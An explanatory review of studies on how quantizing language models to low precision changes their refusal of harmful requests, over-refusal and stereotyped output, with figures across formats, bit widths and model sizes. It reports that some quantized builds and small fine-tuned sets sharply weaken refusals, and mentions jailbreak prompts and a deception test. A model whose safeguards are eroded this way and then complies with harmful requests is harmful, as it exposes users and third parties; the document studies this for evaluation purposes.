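# Uneven safety loss in quantized language models: very low precision, non-English languages and long inputs

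## What is quantization, and what counts as a loss of safety?

Quantization shrinks a language model by storing its numbers with fewer bits than its developer used in training. Most developers train models at 16 bits per number. People who want to run one on a laptop, phone or single graphics card usually run a copy at eight bits, four bits or fewer. Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B takes up 14.96 GiB at 16 bits and 4.58 GiB in a popular four-bit copy, which also generates text about two and a half times as fast. Those figures come from *quantize*, documentation for llama.cpp, a widely used program for making and running such copies. Levine, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Llamas on the Web*, counted 177,691 models in llama.cpp's file format on the sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026.

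Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests and usually test this at full precision, before anyone makes a smaller, quantized copy. Users mostly assume the copy behaves the same way. Some studies have found that it is less safe, especially at very low precision, in languages other than English, and on long inputs. Others have found little change, or models that refuse more than before. The studies disagree partly because they differ in what they rounded, how far they rounded it, and what they counted as unsafe.

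### Rounding to a grid

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that range from a single character to a whole word. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training. To choose the next token, the model multiplies a numerical representation of the text so far by a series of large tables of weights and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. Rounding the weights shifts those scores a little.

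The plainest method, round-to-nearest, works on small groups of weights, often 32 to 128 at a time. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write it as:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here w is a weight, N is the number of bits and max|w| is the largest absolute value in the group. Δ is the group's scale, the spacing between neighbouring points on the grid. The file stores one Δ per group and only a small whole number, round(w / Δ), for each weight. Four bits can represent sixteen such numbers, three bits eight, and two bits four.

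For example, a group of four weights might be −0.80, 0.33, −0.14 and 0.07. The largest absolute value is 0.80, so Δ is 0.80/8 = 0.10 at four bits, 0.80/4 = 0.20 at three bits and 0.80/2 = 0.40 at two bits.

| Original weight | 4 bits (Δ = 0.10) | 3 bits (Δ = 0.20) | 2 bits (Δ = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
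| 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At three bits the smallest weight rounds to zero, and at two bits only the two largest stay nonzero. Removing a bit doubles the spacing Δ. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) uses a slightly different grid, with 2^N − 1 steps across the range, so the spacing grows by a factor of 2.1 from four bits to three and 2.3 from three to two.

If rounding errors are spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, their variance is Δ²/12. Removing one bit roughly doubles the spacing Δ, so the average squared error becomes about four times larger. In the example, the squared errors add up to 0.0034 at four bits and 0.0134 at three, close to a fourfold increase. At two bits they add up to only 0.0294, because four weights are too few to follow the average reliably. One unusually large weight sets the spacing for all the other weights in its group, so smaller groups limit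 how many weights it affects.

### Methods and formats

Several of the better quantization methods, unlike round-to-nearest, do not treat every weight alike. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) introduced GPTQ, which rounds a layer's weights column by column and, after each step, adjusts the weights not yet rounded to offset the rounding error. The goal is to preserve the layer's output on calibration data, a small set of sample texts.

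AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) relies less on calibration data. Lin and colleagues found that a small share of weights, those that multiply the largest intermediate values, matter far more than the rest. Rounding OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, to three bits raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns lower probability to real text, so lower is better. Keeping 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits brought it back down to 11.39. Mixed precision is hard to run efficiently on hardware, so AWQ instead scales the important channels up before rounding and compensates afterwards, which reduces their relative error. Lin and colleagues also warn that GPTQ can overfit its calibration text, which is a concern for any model whose users write in a language missing from that text.

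NF4, a four-bit format from the fine-tuning method QLoRA, has sixteen unevenly spaced values. They are close together near zero, where most weights are, and further apart at the extremes.

GGUF is llama.cpp's file format, which supports many kinds of quantized weights. Q8_0 uses eight bits per weight, in blocks of 32 that share a scale. Q4_K_M and Q2_K belong to a later family, the K-quants, which divide blocks of 256 weights into smaller blocks with their own scales and then quantize those scales too. The digit in each name is the nominal number of bits per weight, and a final S, M or L means a small, medium or large variant. These formats don't require calibration data. Users can supply some to compute an "importance matrix", which helps reduce rounding error in the weights that matter most, according to Qwen's guide *llama.cpp*.

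Eight-bit methods often round a model's intermediate values, called activations, as well as its weights. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) tested three such methods in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*. SmoothQuant and LLM.int8() convert weights and activations to eight-bit whole numbers, and FP8 converts both to eight-bit floating-point numbers. SmoothQuant fixes its settings beforehand, while the other two adapt theirs as the model runs. Software can also quantize the KV cache, the stored intermediate values that a model uses to refer back to earlier text.

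These methods all start from a finished model, whereas quantization-aware training lets the model adjust to the coarse grid while it is still learning. Lin and colleagues thought this too expensive for large models in 2023, but that view now looks dated. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2.6 for use at low precision and officially released it at four bits. The community model card *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* lists a matching file of 544 GiB at 4.549 bits per weight. The four-bit version of such a model is the original, so there may be no 16-bit release to compare it with.

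### Effective bits per weight

The name of a build (one particular quantized copy) gives only its nominal precision. A better guide is effective bits per weight, which is the total bits stored for the weights, including scales, divided by the number of weights. Scales explain part of the difference between nominal and effective precision. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested four-bit builds in which each group of 64 weights has a scale and an offset. The scale and offset take 16 bits each, so they add 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight, for a total of 4.50. With groups of 32, the total is 5.00.

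In very small builds, most of the gap comes from mixed precision. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured a build of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B labeled as 2-bit, UD-IQ2_XXS. It averages 2.789 bits per weight, about 40% more than its label indicates. The multilayer perceptrons, which contain most of a typical model's weights, use 2.14 bits per weight. The attention weights, which relate tokens to one another, use 3.55 bits, and the output head, which produces the final scores, uses 4.53. A few small normalization tensors are stored at 32 bits.

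| Model | Build | Nominal bits | Effective bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Q8_0 | 8 | 8.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Q4_K_M | 4 | 4.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Q2_K | 2 | 3.16 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | UD-IQ2_XXS | 2 | 2.79 |
| Gemma-4-31B | UD-IQ2_XXS | 2 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Bonsai Q1_0 | 1 | 1.13 |

The Llama figures are from llama.cpp and the others are from Ferrara. Three builds in the table are called "2-bit", but the largest uses over 40% more bits per weight than the smallest. Sorting results by label can therefore make a difference in compression look like a difference between models. Published estimates can also be unreliable. For example, Kurt gives about 4.5 bits for Q4_K_M, well under llama.cpp's figure of 4.89. The one-bit Bonsai build uses close to one bit per weight because it keeps the main parts of the network at the same precision, with one scale for every 128 weights.

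### What safety tests count

The most common measure of safety is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Many studies instead report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful reply. A model that declined every request would score perfectly on both, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests. A common test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

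Some replies neither refuse a harmful request nor help with it. When Al Hakim and colleagues applied SmoothQuant to Google's Gemma-7B, the quantized model stopped producing sensible text. On a benchmark where they allowed the label "invalid", 99.8% of its replies to harmful English requests were unintelligible or irrelevant, and none counted as safe or unsafe. On two other benchmarks, where the scoring had no such label, the same model had an attack success rate of 100%, which on its own would wrongly suggest that it helped with every harmful request. Al Hakim and colleagues left this model out of their later analysis.

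One of the two forms of bias test is multiple choice. BBQ, for example, describes a situation, asks a question about the people in it and offers three answers, one of them "unknown". If the description does not give enough information to answer, the question is ambiguous and "unknown" is correct. MBBQ, the multilingual version that Al Hakim and colleagues used, subtracts the number of anti-stereotypical answers from the number of stereotypical ones and divides by the number of ambiguous questions, so zero is ideal. A model that fails at the task can also score zero, so a bias score needs to be read alongside an accuracy score. The Gemma build that wrote nonsense scored 0.000 on ambiguous questions in Dutch, an apparent improvement on the original's −0.004, but it answered only 15% of all the Dutch questions correctly.

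Open-ended tests use a question that leaves room for a stereotype and check whether the model introduces one in its answer. The results can differ sharply from those of multiple-choice tests. Ferrara's builds scored almost perfectly on multiple choice, but they introduced stereotypes in about a quarter of open-ended answers by one judge's count and in 4 to 8% by another's.

### Who labels the replies

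The judges in that comparison were language models. An LLM judge receives the request, the reply and a set of instructions, and returns a label such as "refused" or "complied". The older method searches replies for phrases like "I cannot", which takes little compute but is crude. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) used both methods and found that their refusal rates for a single build could differ by 65 percentage points.

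LLM judges agree with one another fairly well. Kadadekar had two of them label the same 11,470 replies, and they agreed on 89.9% overall but only 73.8% when judging truthfulness. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because two models can make the same mistakes. Kaya compared a judge's labels with his own and found 78 to 90% agreement across three models. For one of these models, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies harmful and Kaya labelled 38.3% harmful. Many of the disputed replies began to comply and then hit the length limit. Kaya tended to count these as harmful and the judge did not.

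This kind of error does little damage if it affects the original and quantized models equally. It does more if quantization changes the length, opening or fluency of the replies, or if the judge handles some languages better than others.

Labels on individual prompts are also unstable. Kaya's eight-bit builds assigned almost the same likelihoods to text as the originals, yet the judge's label changed on 3 to 10% of prompts. The changes went in both directions, and the overall rate barely moved. Kaya therefore reports the paired shift, which is the change in a rate when the original and the build answer the same prompts. Kaya compares this with the shift of an eight-bit build as a check on ordinary noise.

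### Two senses of "disproportionate"

The claim that quantization damages safety disproportionately can mean that safety falls further in one condition than in another, for example at two bits than at four, or in Korean than in English. Testing this requires four refusal rates, one for the original model and one for the quantized model in each condition. The result also depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original rate. If refusals fall from 90% to 80% in one condition and from 20% to 10% in another, both have fallen by 10 points, but the model has lost a ninth of its refusals in the first condition and half in the second.

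The other meaning is that safety falls further than general ability does. Under Kadadekar's rule, a build is a "hidden danger" if its quality drops by no more than 2 points, or improves, while its refusal rate drops by at least 10 points. For example, the refusal rate of a GPTQ build of Microsoft's small model phi-2 fell by 55 points while its quality score rose by 3.

The rule's weakness is its measure of quality. Kadadekar mainly uses BERTScore, which rates how closely a reply resembles a reference text. Two builds gained more than 8 points on it after rounding, but rounding is unlikely to have made them more capable. The score probably tracks something other than ability, so some of the builds classed as hidden dangers may have become worse overall, not just less safe. Accuracy on hard questions with known answers would be a stricter test of quality.

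Whether safety loss is uneven across languages is a separate question from whether safety falls further than general ability. Suppose a quantized model handles Korean so badly that it fails ordinary questions in Korean as often as it fails to refuse harmful ones. Its loss is uneven across languages, but safety has fallen no further than ability, and a routine quality test in Korean would reveal the problem. Another model might keep all its skills but refuse harmful requests 20 percentage points less often in every language. Only a direct test of refusal would detect that loss, and testing in English would work as well as testing in any other language.

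## Does safety fall sharply below four bits?

A common rule of thumb is that four bits per weight is tolerable and three is not. It goes back to Hong, Duan and colleagues, who examined models compressed with AWQ and GPTQ in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024). According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), they found that moderate four-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness, compared with coarser compression.

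Other work from the same year found problems at lower bit widths. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such studies. Liu and colleagues found that models mostly kept their performance at three to four bits. Jin and colleagues found that truthfulness dropped sharply at two bits under GPTQ, while social biases changed little.

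Later studies do not fully support either of the rule's predictions. The first is that four-bit builds stay close to their originals whatever method produced them, and the second is that most models lose safety at three bits.

### One set of tests for 51 builds

Kadadekar ran the most direct comparison of formats, testing 51 pairings of model and format. The six models came from four families, and none was larger than about seven billion parameters. Six of the pairings were baselines, 34 were GGUF builds from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, and 11 were four-bit builds made with AWQ or GPTQ. Each build answered the same 468 safety prompts, a mixture of plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards), and questions testing truthfulness and bias. Google's Gemma 3 12B judged the replies.

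The table gives the largest change in judged refusal that any model showed in each format. Kadadekar reports the size of these changes but not their direction.

| Format | Effective bits per weight (approx.) | Builds | Largest change in judged refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6.5 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.5 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.5 | 6 | 8.2 |
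| Q2_K | 3.2 | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4.0 | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4.0 | 6 | 51.4 |

The bit counts for Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K are llama.cpp's figures for Llama-3.1-8B, and the others come from Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3*.

The GGUF builds roughly fit the rule that safety falls sharply below four bits. Safety changes little down to Q4_K_M, but below that the largest loss among the six models grows to 8 and then 16 points. The typical loss is smaller. Nearly all the changes are multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each build was tested on about 220 refusal prompts. The 2.7-point change at Q4_K_M would then be six prompts.

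AWQ and GPTQ don't follow this pattern. They store more bits per weight than Q3_K_S or Q2_K, but their worst losses are three to seven times as large, so choosing a build from this matrix by bit count would have led to the wrong choice.

### Steady quality scores, collapsing refusal

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds met Kadadekar's definition of a hidden danger, in which quality holds and refusal falls by at least 10 points. Llama-3.2-1B lost the most refusal, 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ. Llama-3.2-3B lost 23 and 21 points, and Mistral-7B lost 16 and 12. The seventh was the phi-2 build described earlier. Only two GGUF builds met the definition, Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_S and Qwen2.5-7B at Q2_K, with losses of 14 and 12 points. Mistral-7B at Q2_K missed it only because its quality score fell by 2.12 points, slightly over the limit.

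These refusal losses are measured with a different score from the judge's, so a GPTQ build can lose 68 points here even though the largest judged change for GPTQ is 51. The overall finding does not depend on one judge, since none of these ten builds changed category when Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled the replies.

The other AWQ and GPTQ builds were Qwen models. Both builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost quality and refusal together, so an ordinary quality test would have caught them. By elimination, the two builds of Qwen2.5-7B were the only ones of the 11 that passed Kadadekar's checks. That model's Q2_K build failed while these two passed, which is the reverse of the usual order.

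One explanation for the hidden dangers is that refusal is more fragile than the rest of a model's behaviour. Kadadekar looked for signs of this inside the models and found little that predicted which builds would fail. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was true in harmless builds as well as dangerous ones.

The difference might instead come from the software. The GGUF builds ran in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran through their own software libraries. Programs can format a user's request differently before passing it to the model, and a small chat model may stop refusing if the format is wrong. AWQ and GPTQ round weights quite differently, yet Llama-3.2-1B's quality score rose by almost the same amount under both, 8.3 and 8.5 points. A shared change in formatting would explain that more easily than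 two different kinds of rounding error. Kadadekar's matrix can't separate the effect of the quantization method from that of the software, because the two change together.

### Refusal at about one bit

Ferrara found the opposite in a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The model refused directly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark about as often in three compressed builds as it did at 16 bits.

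| Measure (%) | 16 bits | 5.24 bits | 2.79 bits | 1.13 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of direct harmful requests | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 94.7 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 87.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 98.7 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 96.7 |
| Open-ended stereotypes, Claude as judge | not measured | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
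| Open-ended stereotypes, Qwen as judge | not measured | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

At the lowest precision, the model's general-knowledge score fell 7 points but its refusal rate barely fell, so ability declined more than safety. Ferrara attributes this to the model favoring refusal of harmful requests by a wide margin.

The build in the 1.13-bit column is Bonsai, which was made for very low precision from end to end, and Ferrara at one point describes it as a separate backbone. The two larger builds are ordinary mixed-precision GGUF files. Bonsai's result therefore shows that a one-bit model can refuse reliably, but not that an ordinary model rounded to one bit would still do so. The lowest-precision conventional builds in the study are Qwen3.6-27B at 2.79 bits and Google's Gemma-4-31B at 2.22 bits. The Gemma build refused about 96% of the time, at a precision well below the supposed four-bit limit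 and also below the 3.2 bits of a typical Q2_K file.

### Do stereotypes increase with compression?

Ferrara's main claim is that the compressed builds gave near-perfect multiple-choice answers but still produced stereotypes in open-ended ones. That gap is real, but we can't tell whether quantization caused the stereotypes, because Ferrara doesn't report how often the 16-bit original produced them in open-ended answers.

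A rise in the rate across the compressed builds would be indirect evidence, but the two judge models give different results. With Qwen3-8B as judge, the rate nearly doubles between 5.24 bits and 1.13 bits. With Claude as judge, it rises by 3 points and then stays flat. Claude's labels are more reliable here. On a smaller set of 160 answers, they matched those of Google's Gemini 85% of the time, while the Qwen judge's labels were uncorrelated with either. The Qwen judge also comes from the same model family as the model it judged.

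A screen of five smaller model families, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, found no clear change either. Claude found stereotypes in 20 to 30% of answers in every family, and within each family the uncertainty ranges for the eight-bit and two-bit builds overlapped. Eight-bit builds are normally very close to their originals, so most of these stereotypes probably predate quantization. But with only 60 answers per build, the screen could easily have missed a moderate increase.

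The best evidence for a rise comes from a different benchmark, CEB, which measures how often a model continues a text in a biased way. Claude judged 13.5% of continuations biased at 5.24 bits and 23.0% at 2.79 bits, while the Qwen judge's figures were 3.5% and 21.9%. With about 960 answers per build, sampling error is unlikely to explain either increase. The comparison also excludes the one-bit model, which was made differently. Compression may well increase some kinds of biased writing in Qwen3.6-27B, but this evidence comes from one pair of builds on one benchmark, and the main stereotype test does not show the same rise under the same independent judge.

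The stereotypes were mostly moderate. An independent judge rated 48 answers from the one-bit build that the Qwen judge had marked as endorsing a stereotype, using a scale from 0 (no biased content) to 4. The average was 1.83, ten answers scored 0, and none scored 4.

Overall scores on multiple-choice tests can also hide changes in individual answers. Ferrara cites *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026), in which three-bit quantization made 6 to 21% of previously unbiased answers on BBQ stereotypical. This figure counts changes in one direction only, so the overall score would stay about the same if a similar number of stereotypical answers became unbiased. Hua and colleagues, whom Ferrara also cites, found that such changes often cancel out overall while results for particular social groups change greatly.

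### Is there a threshold?

Finding a threshold requires comparing versions of the same model quantized to several precisions by the same method. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Q-resafe*. The unquantized model gave harmful replies to 0.3% of harmful requests.

| Attack success rate (%) | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 10.5 | 17.1 | 15.1 | 41.7 |
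| 4 bits | 17.4 | 18.5 | 16.9 | 42.3 |
| 3 bits | 29.5 | 28.6 | 25.4 | 67.3 |
| 2 bits | 38.6 | 40.1 | 36.9 | 82.0 |

AQLM encodes small groups of weights together, choosing each group's values from a learned list. LLM-QAT trains the model to compensate for rounding, and QLoRA trains a small set of extra weights on top of a quantized model.

All four methods get 20 to 40 points worse between four bits and two. AWQ and QLoRA worsen most between four and three bits, where Chen and colleagues place the steepest rise, but AQLM and LLM-QAT worsen most between three and two. The safety loss does not level off at two bits.

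For three of the four methods, the biggest jump in attack success is from the original model to eight bits, even though rounding should have almost no effect at that precision. Each extra bit should cut the average squared error to a quarter, so the error at eight bits should be about 1/256 of the error at four. Yet attack success differs by less than 2 points between eight and four bits for AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, so rounding can't be the main cause of the first jump.

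Those three methods also fine-tune the model on sample conversations, and fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the samples are harmless. The results in the table come from fine-tuning on ten ordinary conversations. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with ten examples designed to make the model more compliant, the figure for the four-bit LLM-QAT build rose from 16.9% to 82.9%.

AWQ doesn't involve fine-tuning, so something else must explain its jump. Part of the cause may be the sampling settings, which control how randomly a model's words are selected. In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues tried six of these settings. The original model complied with 18 to 30% of harmful requests, far above the earlier 0.3%. The eight-bit AWQ build complied with 29 to 39%, and the four-bit build with 30 to 42%. Quantization still made the model less safe, but most of the loss had already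 occurred at eight bits. That is hard to reconcile with Kaya's eight-bit builds, whose overall rates barely changed.

The audit by Kharinaev and colleagues is further evidence against a fixed limit. Ferrara credits it with documenting weaker alignment across 66 builds. A version with 24 settings covers Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in detail, using 1,067 difficult English prompts. Llama's answers were safe 93.1% of the time at full precision, 89.0% with two-bit AQLM, and 84.4% with four-bit QuIP#. For Mistral, two-bit AQLM scored slightly higher than four-bit QUIK, at 77.9% to 76.4%. QUIK had been the best four-bit method for Llama, with no loss of safety, so the ranking of methods also differed between the two models.

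In the same audit, five linguists rated Llama's answers as safe 90.6% of the time at full precision and 78.8% in the two-bit QuIP# build. About half of that 12-point drop came from an increase in unsafe answers, and nearly all the rest came from gibberish or repetition. General ability also fell, with accuracy on HotPotQA, a test of factual questions based on supplied text, dropping from 68.4% to 61.7%. There is no clear sign that safety suffered more than general ability.

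Refusal rates fall more abruptly when developers quantize the KV cache and leave the weights alone. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested five models on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. At four bits, DeepSeek-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B all stayed within about 2 percentage points of their original refusal rates. At three bits, DeepSeek-7B's rate fell from 51.9% to 32.8%, but the other models showed no comparable drop, and Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose by 11 points. At two bits, the rates of all five models fell, and Gemma-2-9B's dropped from 71.6% at three bits to 13.4%.

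Safety does drop sharply in most of these models, but the drop comes between three and two bits. The number of bits alone doesn't determine whether a setting is safe. A related conference paper, also titled *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, covers 11 models with up to 72 billion parameters and reports that no bit width was safe for all of them. With one common eight-bit format, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals, roughly 150 times the rate with evenly spaced eight-bit values. Results for the cache don't carry over directly to weights, because cache errors and weight errors enter the model at different points.

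### The smallest models

The clearest evidence that size matters comes from models in the same family. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (*Jagged Robustness*, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters at eight and four bits, using AWQ and a plainer four-bit method labelled INT4. They measured how often each model complied with SORRY-Bench requests it should have declined.

The 4B model's compliance rate rose from 14.7% at full precision to 19.0% under INT4. On 300 prompts that is a difference of 13 replies, which could be chance. Under AWQ, compliance fell to 11.0%. On a test of willingness to deceive, the rate rose more, from 42.7% to 53.7% under INT4. But the same build's success rate on ordinary requests from real users also fell, from 66.0% to 57.7%. Agnihotri and colleagues call this uneven pattern "jagged robustness". It is better evidence that behaviours change by different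 amounts than that safety always degrades first.

In the 1.7B model, compliance rose from 56.7% to 77.6% under INT4, but the share of replies that were largely repetition also went from 3% to 42%, and the model's score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. In one example from the paper, the model is asked for an insult and keeps returning to the word "insinuating" without insulting anyone. If the judge counted such replies as compliance, harmful help increased by less than 21 points, perhaps much less. AWQ did far less damage, with compliance rising by 3.6 points and 7.6% of replies incoherent.

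Kaya cites a paper on a related failure, *Quantization Breaks the Format* (2026), which deals with damage to the chat format in models that run on users' own devices. The chat format consists of the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Damage to this format could weaken refusal without removing any information about harm from the model.

Some small models lose safety without becoming that incoherent, and some tiny models have little safety to lose. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the refusal rate of the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 fell by 18.5 percentage points at four bits when replies were limited to 64 tokens, and by 18.8 points when the limit was 256. However, the study labelled replies by keyword search, which can't distinguish harmful help from nonsense. Three smaller models, SmolLM2-135M,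 SmolLM2-360M and TinyLlama-1.1B, refused few harmful requests even at 16 bits, so their refusal rates can't fall far and can look stable under quantization.

Above that range, the effect of size is less certain. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MOMAT*, tested Llama-2 models with four-bit weights and eight-bit activations. Attack success rose by 3 to 4 points in the 7B model and fell by 1 to 2 points in the 13B model. They conclude that the larger model has enough spare capacity to absorb the quantization error, which could be right, but changes this small are weak evidence. They also recorded a 28.1% attack success rate for the unquantized 7B model on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, while Chen and colleagues recorded 0.3%. If both groups used the chat version, the difference in their test set-ups affected the results more than most of the quantization in either study.

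### Bit width, method and size as predictors

Many of these studies include AWQ, so it is a useful check on how much a user can learn from a build's label. The table shows how safety changed in four-bit AWQ builds. A minus sign means the build was less safe than the original.

| Study | Model | Change in safety (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-1B | −61.8 |
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-3B | −22.7 |
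| Kadadekar | Mistral-7B | −15.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | −4.5 to −17.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma-7B | −5.7 to −7.5 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | −3.6 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | +3.7 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | −3.6 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral-7B | −1.7 |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | −2.6 |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | Gemma-7B | +0.7 |

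The studies used different prompts and scores, so small differences between rows mean little, but large ones are harder to dismiss. Mistral-7B lost 16 points in one study and 2 in another, and Gemma-7B lost 6 to 8 points in one and none in another. Al Hakim and colleagues also tested GPTQ on Gemma-7B and again found no loss. These results make it unlikely that AWQ or GPTQ is dangerous in itself. The losses Kadadekar found probably come partly from how those particular builds were made or run, and partly from how small some of the models were.

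For a given model and quantization method, fewer bits usually means less safety, and conventional two-bit builds of 7B and 8B models often show a substantial loss. Bit width is a poor predictor across methods, since safety can decline at four bits and sometimes survives at three.

The quantization method affects safety a good deal, but no method is best in every case. QUIK was the best four-bit method for one model and the worst for another. The most defensible generalization is that methods that protect important weights preserve safety better than plain rounding when precision is low or the model is small. For methods that also fine-tune the model, the training examples can affect safety more than the number of bits.

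Model size predicts safety loss more consistently, though the evidence is thin. In each of the Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Llama-2 families, the smaller model lost more safety. The two models of around 30 billion parameters kept their refusals when quantized to under three bits. But those models are also newer, and nobody has run the same methods and tests on a family ranging from one to 30 billion parameters, so the effects of size and training are hard to separate.

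None of the three shows how safe a build is to begin with. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) measured how often five models refused harmful medical requests at 16, eight and four bits. At 16 bits, refusal rates already ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, a larger difference than quantization caused in any model. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest drop at four bits, from 37.3% to 30.7%, a loss of 6.6 percentage points, or more than a sixth of its original refusals.

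## Why does rounding change some behaviours and leave others intact?

Qwen3.6-27B kept refusing harmful requests at under three bits per weight, while some much smaller models stopped refusing them at four. Ferrara proposes that rounding adds a similar amount of noise to every behaviour, but that the behaviours less firmly established in a model change first. This could explain both results.

### The margin model

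Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request depends on one choice between a token that begins a refusal and a token that begins a compliant answer. The margin, m, is the refusal token's score minus the other token's score. If the model always picks the higher-scoring token, it refuses whenever m is above zero.

Rounding moves each weight slightly, and each movement shifts the margin by an amount that depends on how sensitive the margin is to that weight:

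shift in m ≈ sum over all weights of (sensitivity × rounding error)

This sum has billions of small terms. If the signs of the errors have nothing to do with the sensitivities, most of the terms cancel, and what remains roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero. Its standard deviation, s, is the noise scale. The refusal flips to compliance when the shift is negative and larger than m, which happens with probability

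P(flip) = Φ(−m / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Removing a bit doubles the spacing of the grid and so doubles s. The original model's margin stays the same, so the ratio m/s halves.

| Margin, in units of s at 4 bits | Flips at 4 bits | Flips at 3 bits | Flips at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8s | almost never | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 4s | 0.003% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 2s | 2.3% | 16% | 31% |
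| 1s | 16% | 31% | 40% |

The noise grows at a steady rate in every row, but the number of flipped refusals doesn't. If the original model refuses 1,000 harmful requests with a margin of 4s, the four-bit build would probably refuse all of them, the three-bit build would answer about 23, and the two-bit build about 159. On a chart, this would look like a threshold between three and two bits. With margins of 1s, no such threshold would appear, because 159 requests would already have flipped at four bits and the later increases would be smaller. When the margin doubles, the same number of refusals flip at a precision one bit lower, so two models can lose their refusals at different precisions even if rounding affects them in the same way.

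Real test sets contain requests with a range of margins, including some that the original model already answers, and rounding flips some of these to refusal. While the rounding noise is small, flips in the two directions nearly cancel, so the overall refusal rate changes much less than the number of flipped decisions would suggest. Removing one bit then doubles the number of flipped decisions but quadruples the change in the refusal rate.

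Ferrara argues that refusals of plainly harmful requests have wide margins because developers train for them directly, as they do for unbiased multiple-choice answers. Developers rarely train models to avoid volunteering stereotypes in open-ended writing, so this behaviour should have a narrow margin. Quantizers also select which layers to protect using coding and chat text, which doesn't identify the weights that suppress stereotypes.

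Ferrara did not measure any margins, however, and describes the account as mechanistic rather than a proof. Refusal in Qwen3.6-27B was stable, which is consistent with a wide margin, but that stability is the only evidence for one. The prediction about stereotypes has less support because the more reliable judge found almost no increase in them on Ferrara's main test.

### Do weakly held decisions flip first?

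Reward models offer a cleaner test because they give each reply a single quality score, so the margin between two replies is the difference between their scores. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) quantized eight reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, using up to four different four-bit methods. They estimated s from half of a benchmark's 2,985 comparisons and used the formula to predict how many of the other half would flip.

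Rounding mostly flipped comparisons with small margins. In each of the 30 combinations of model and method, at least 89% of the flips came from comparisons with margins below 2s. The formula was less accurate in predicting the total number of flips, which it overestimated in all 30 combinations. For the smallest model under NF4, it predicted that 11.8% of comparisons would flip, and 7.5% did.

The same measurements suggest that small models are fragile because rounding can flip more of their decisions. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 24.9% of comparisons had margins below 2s, against 7.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model's margins were more spread out relative to the noise.

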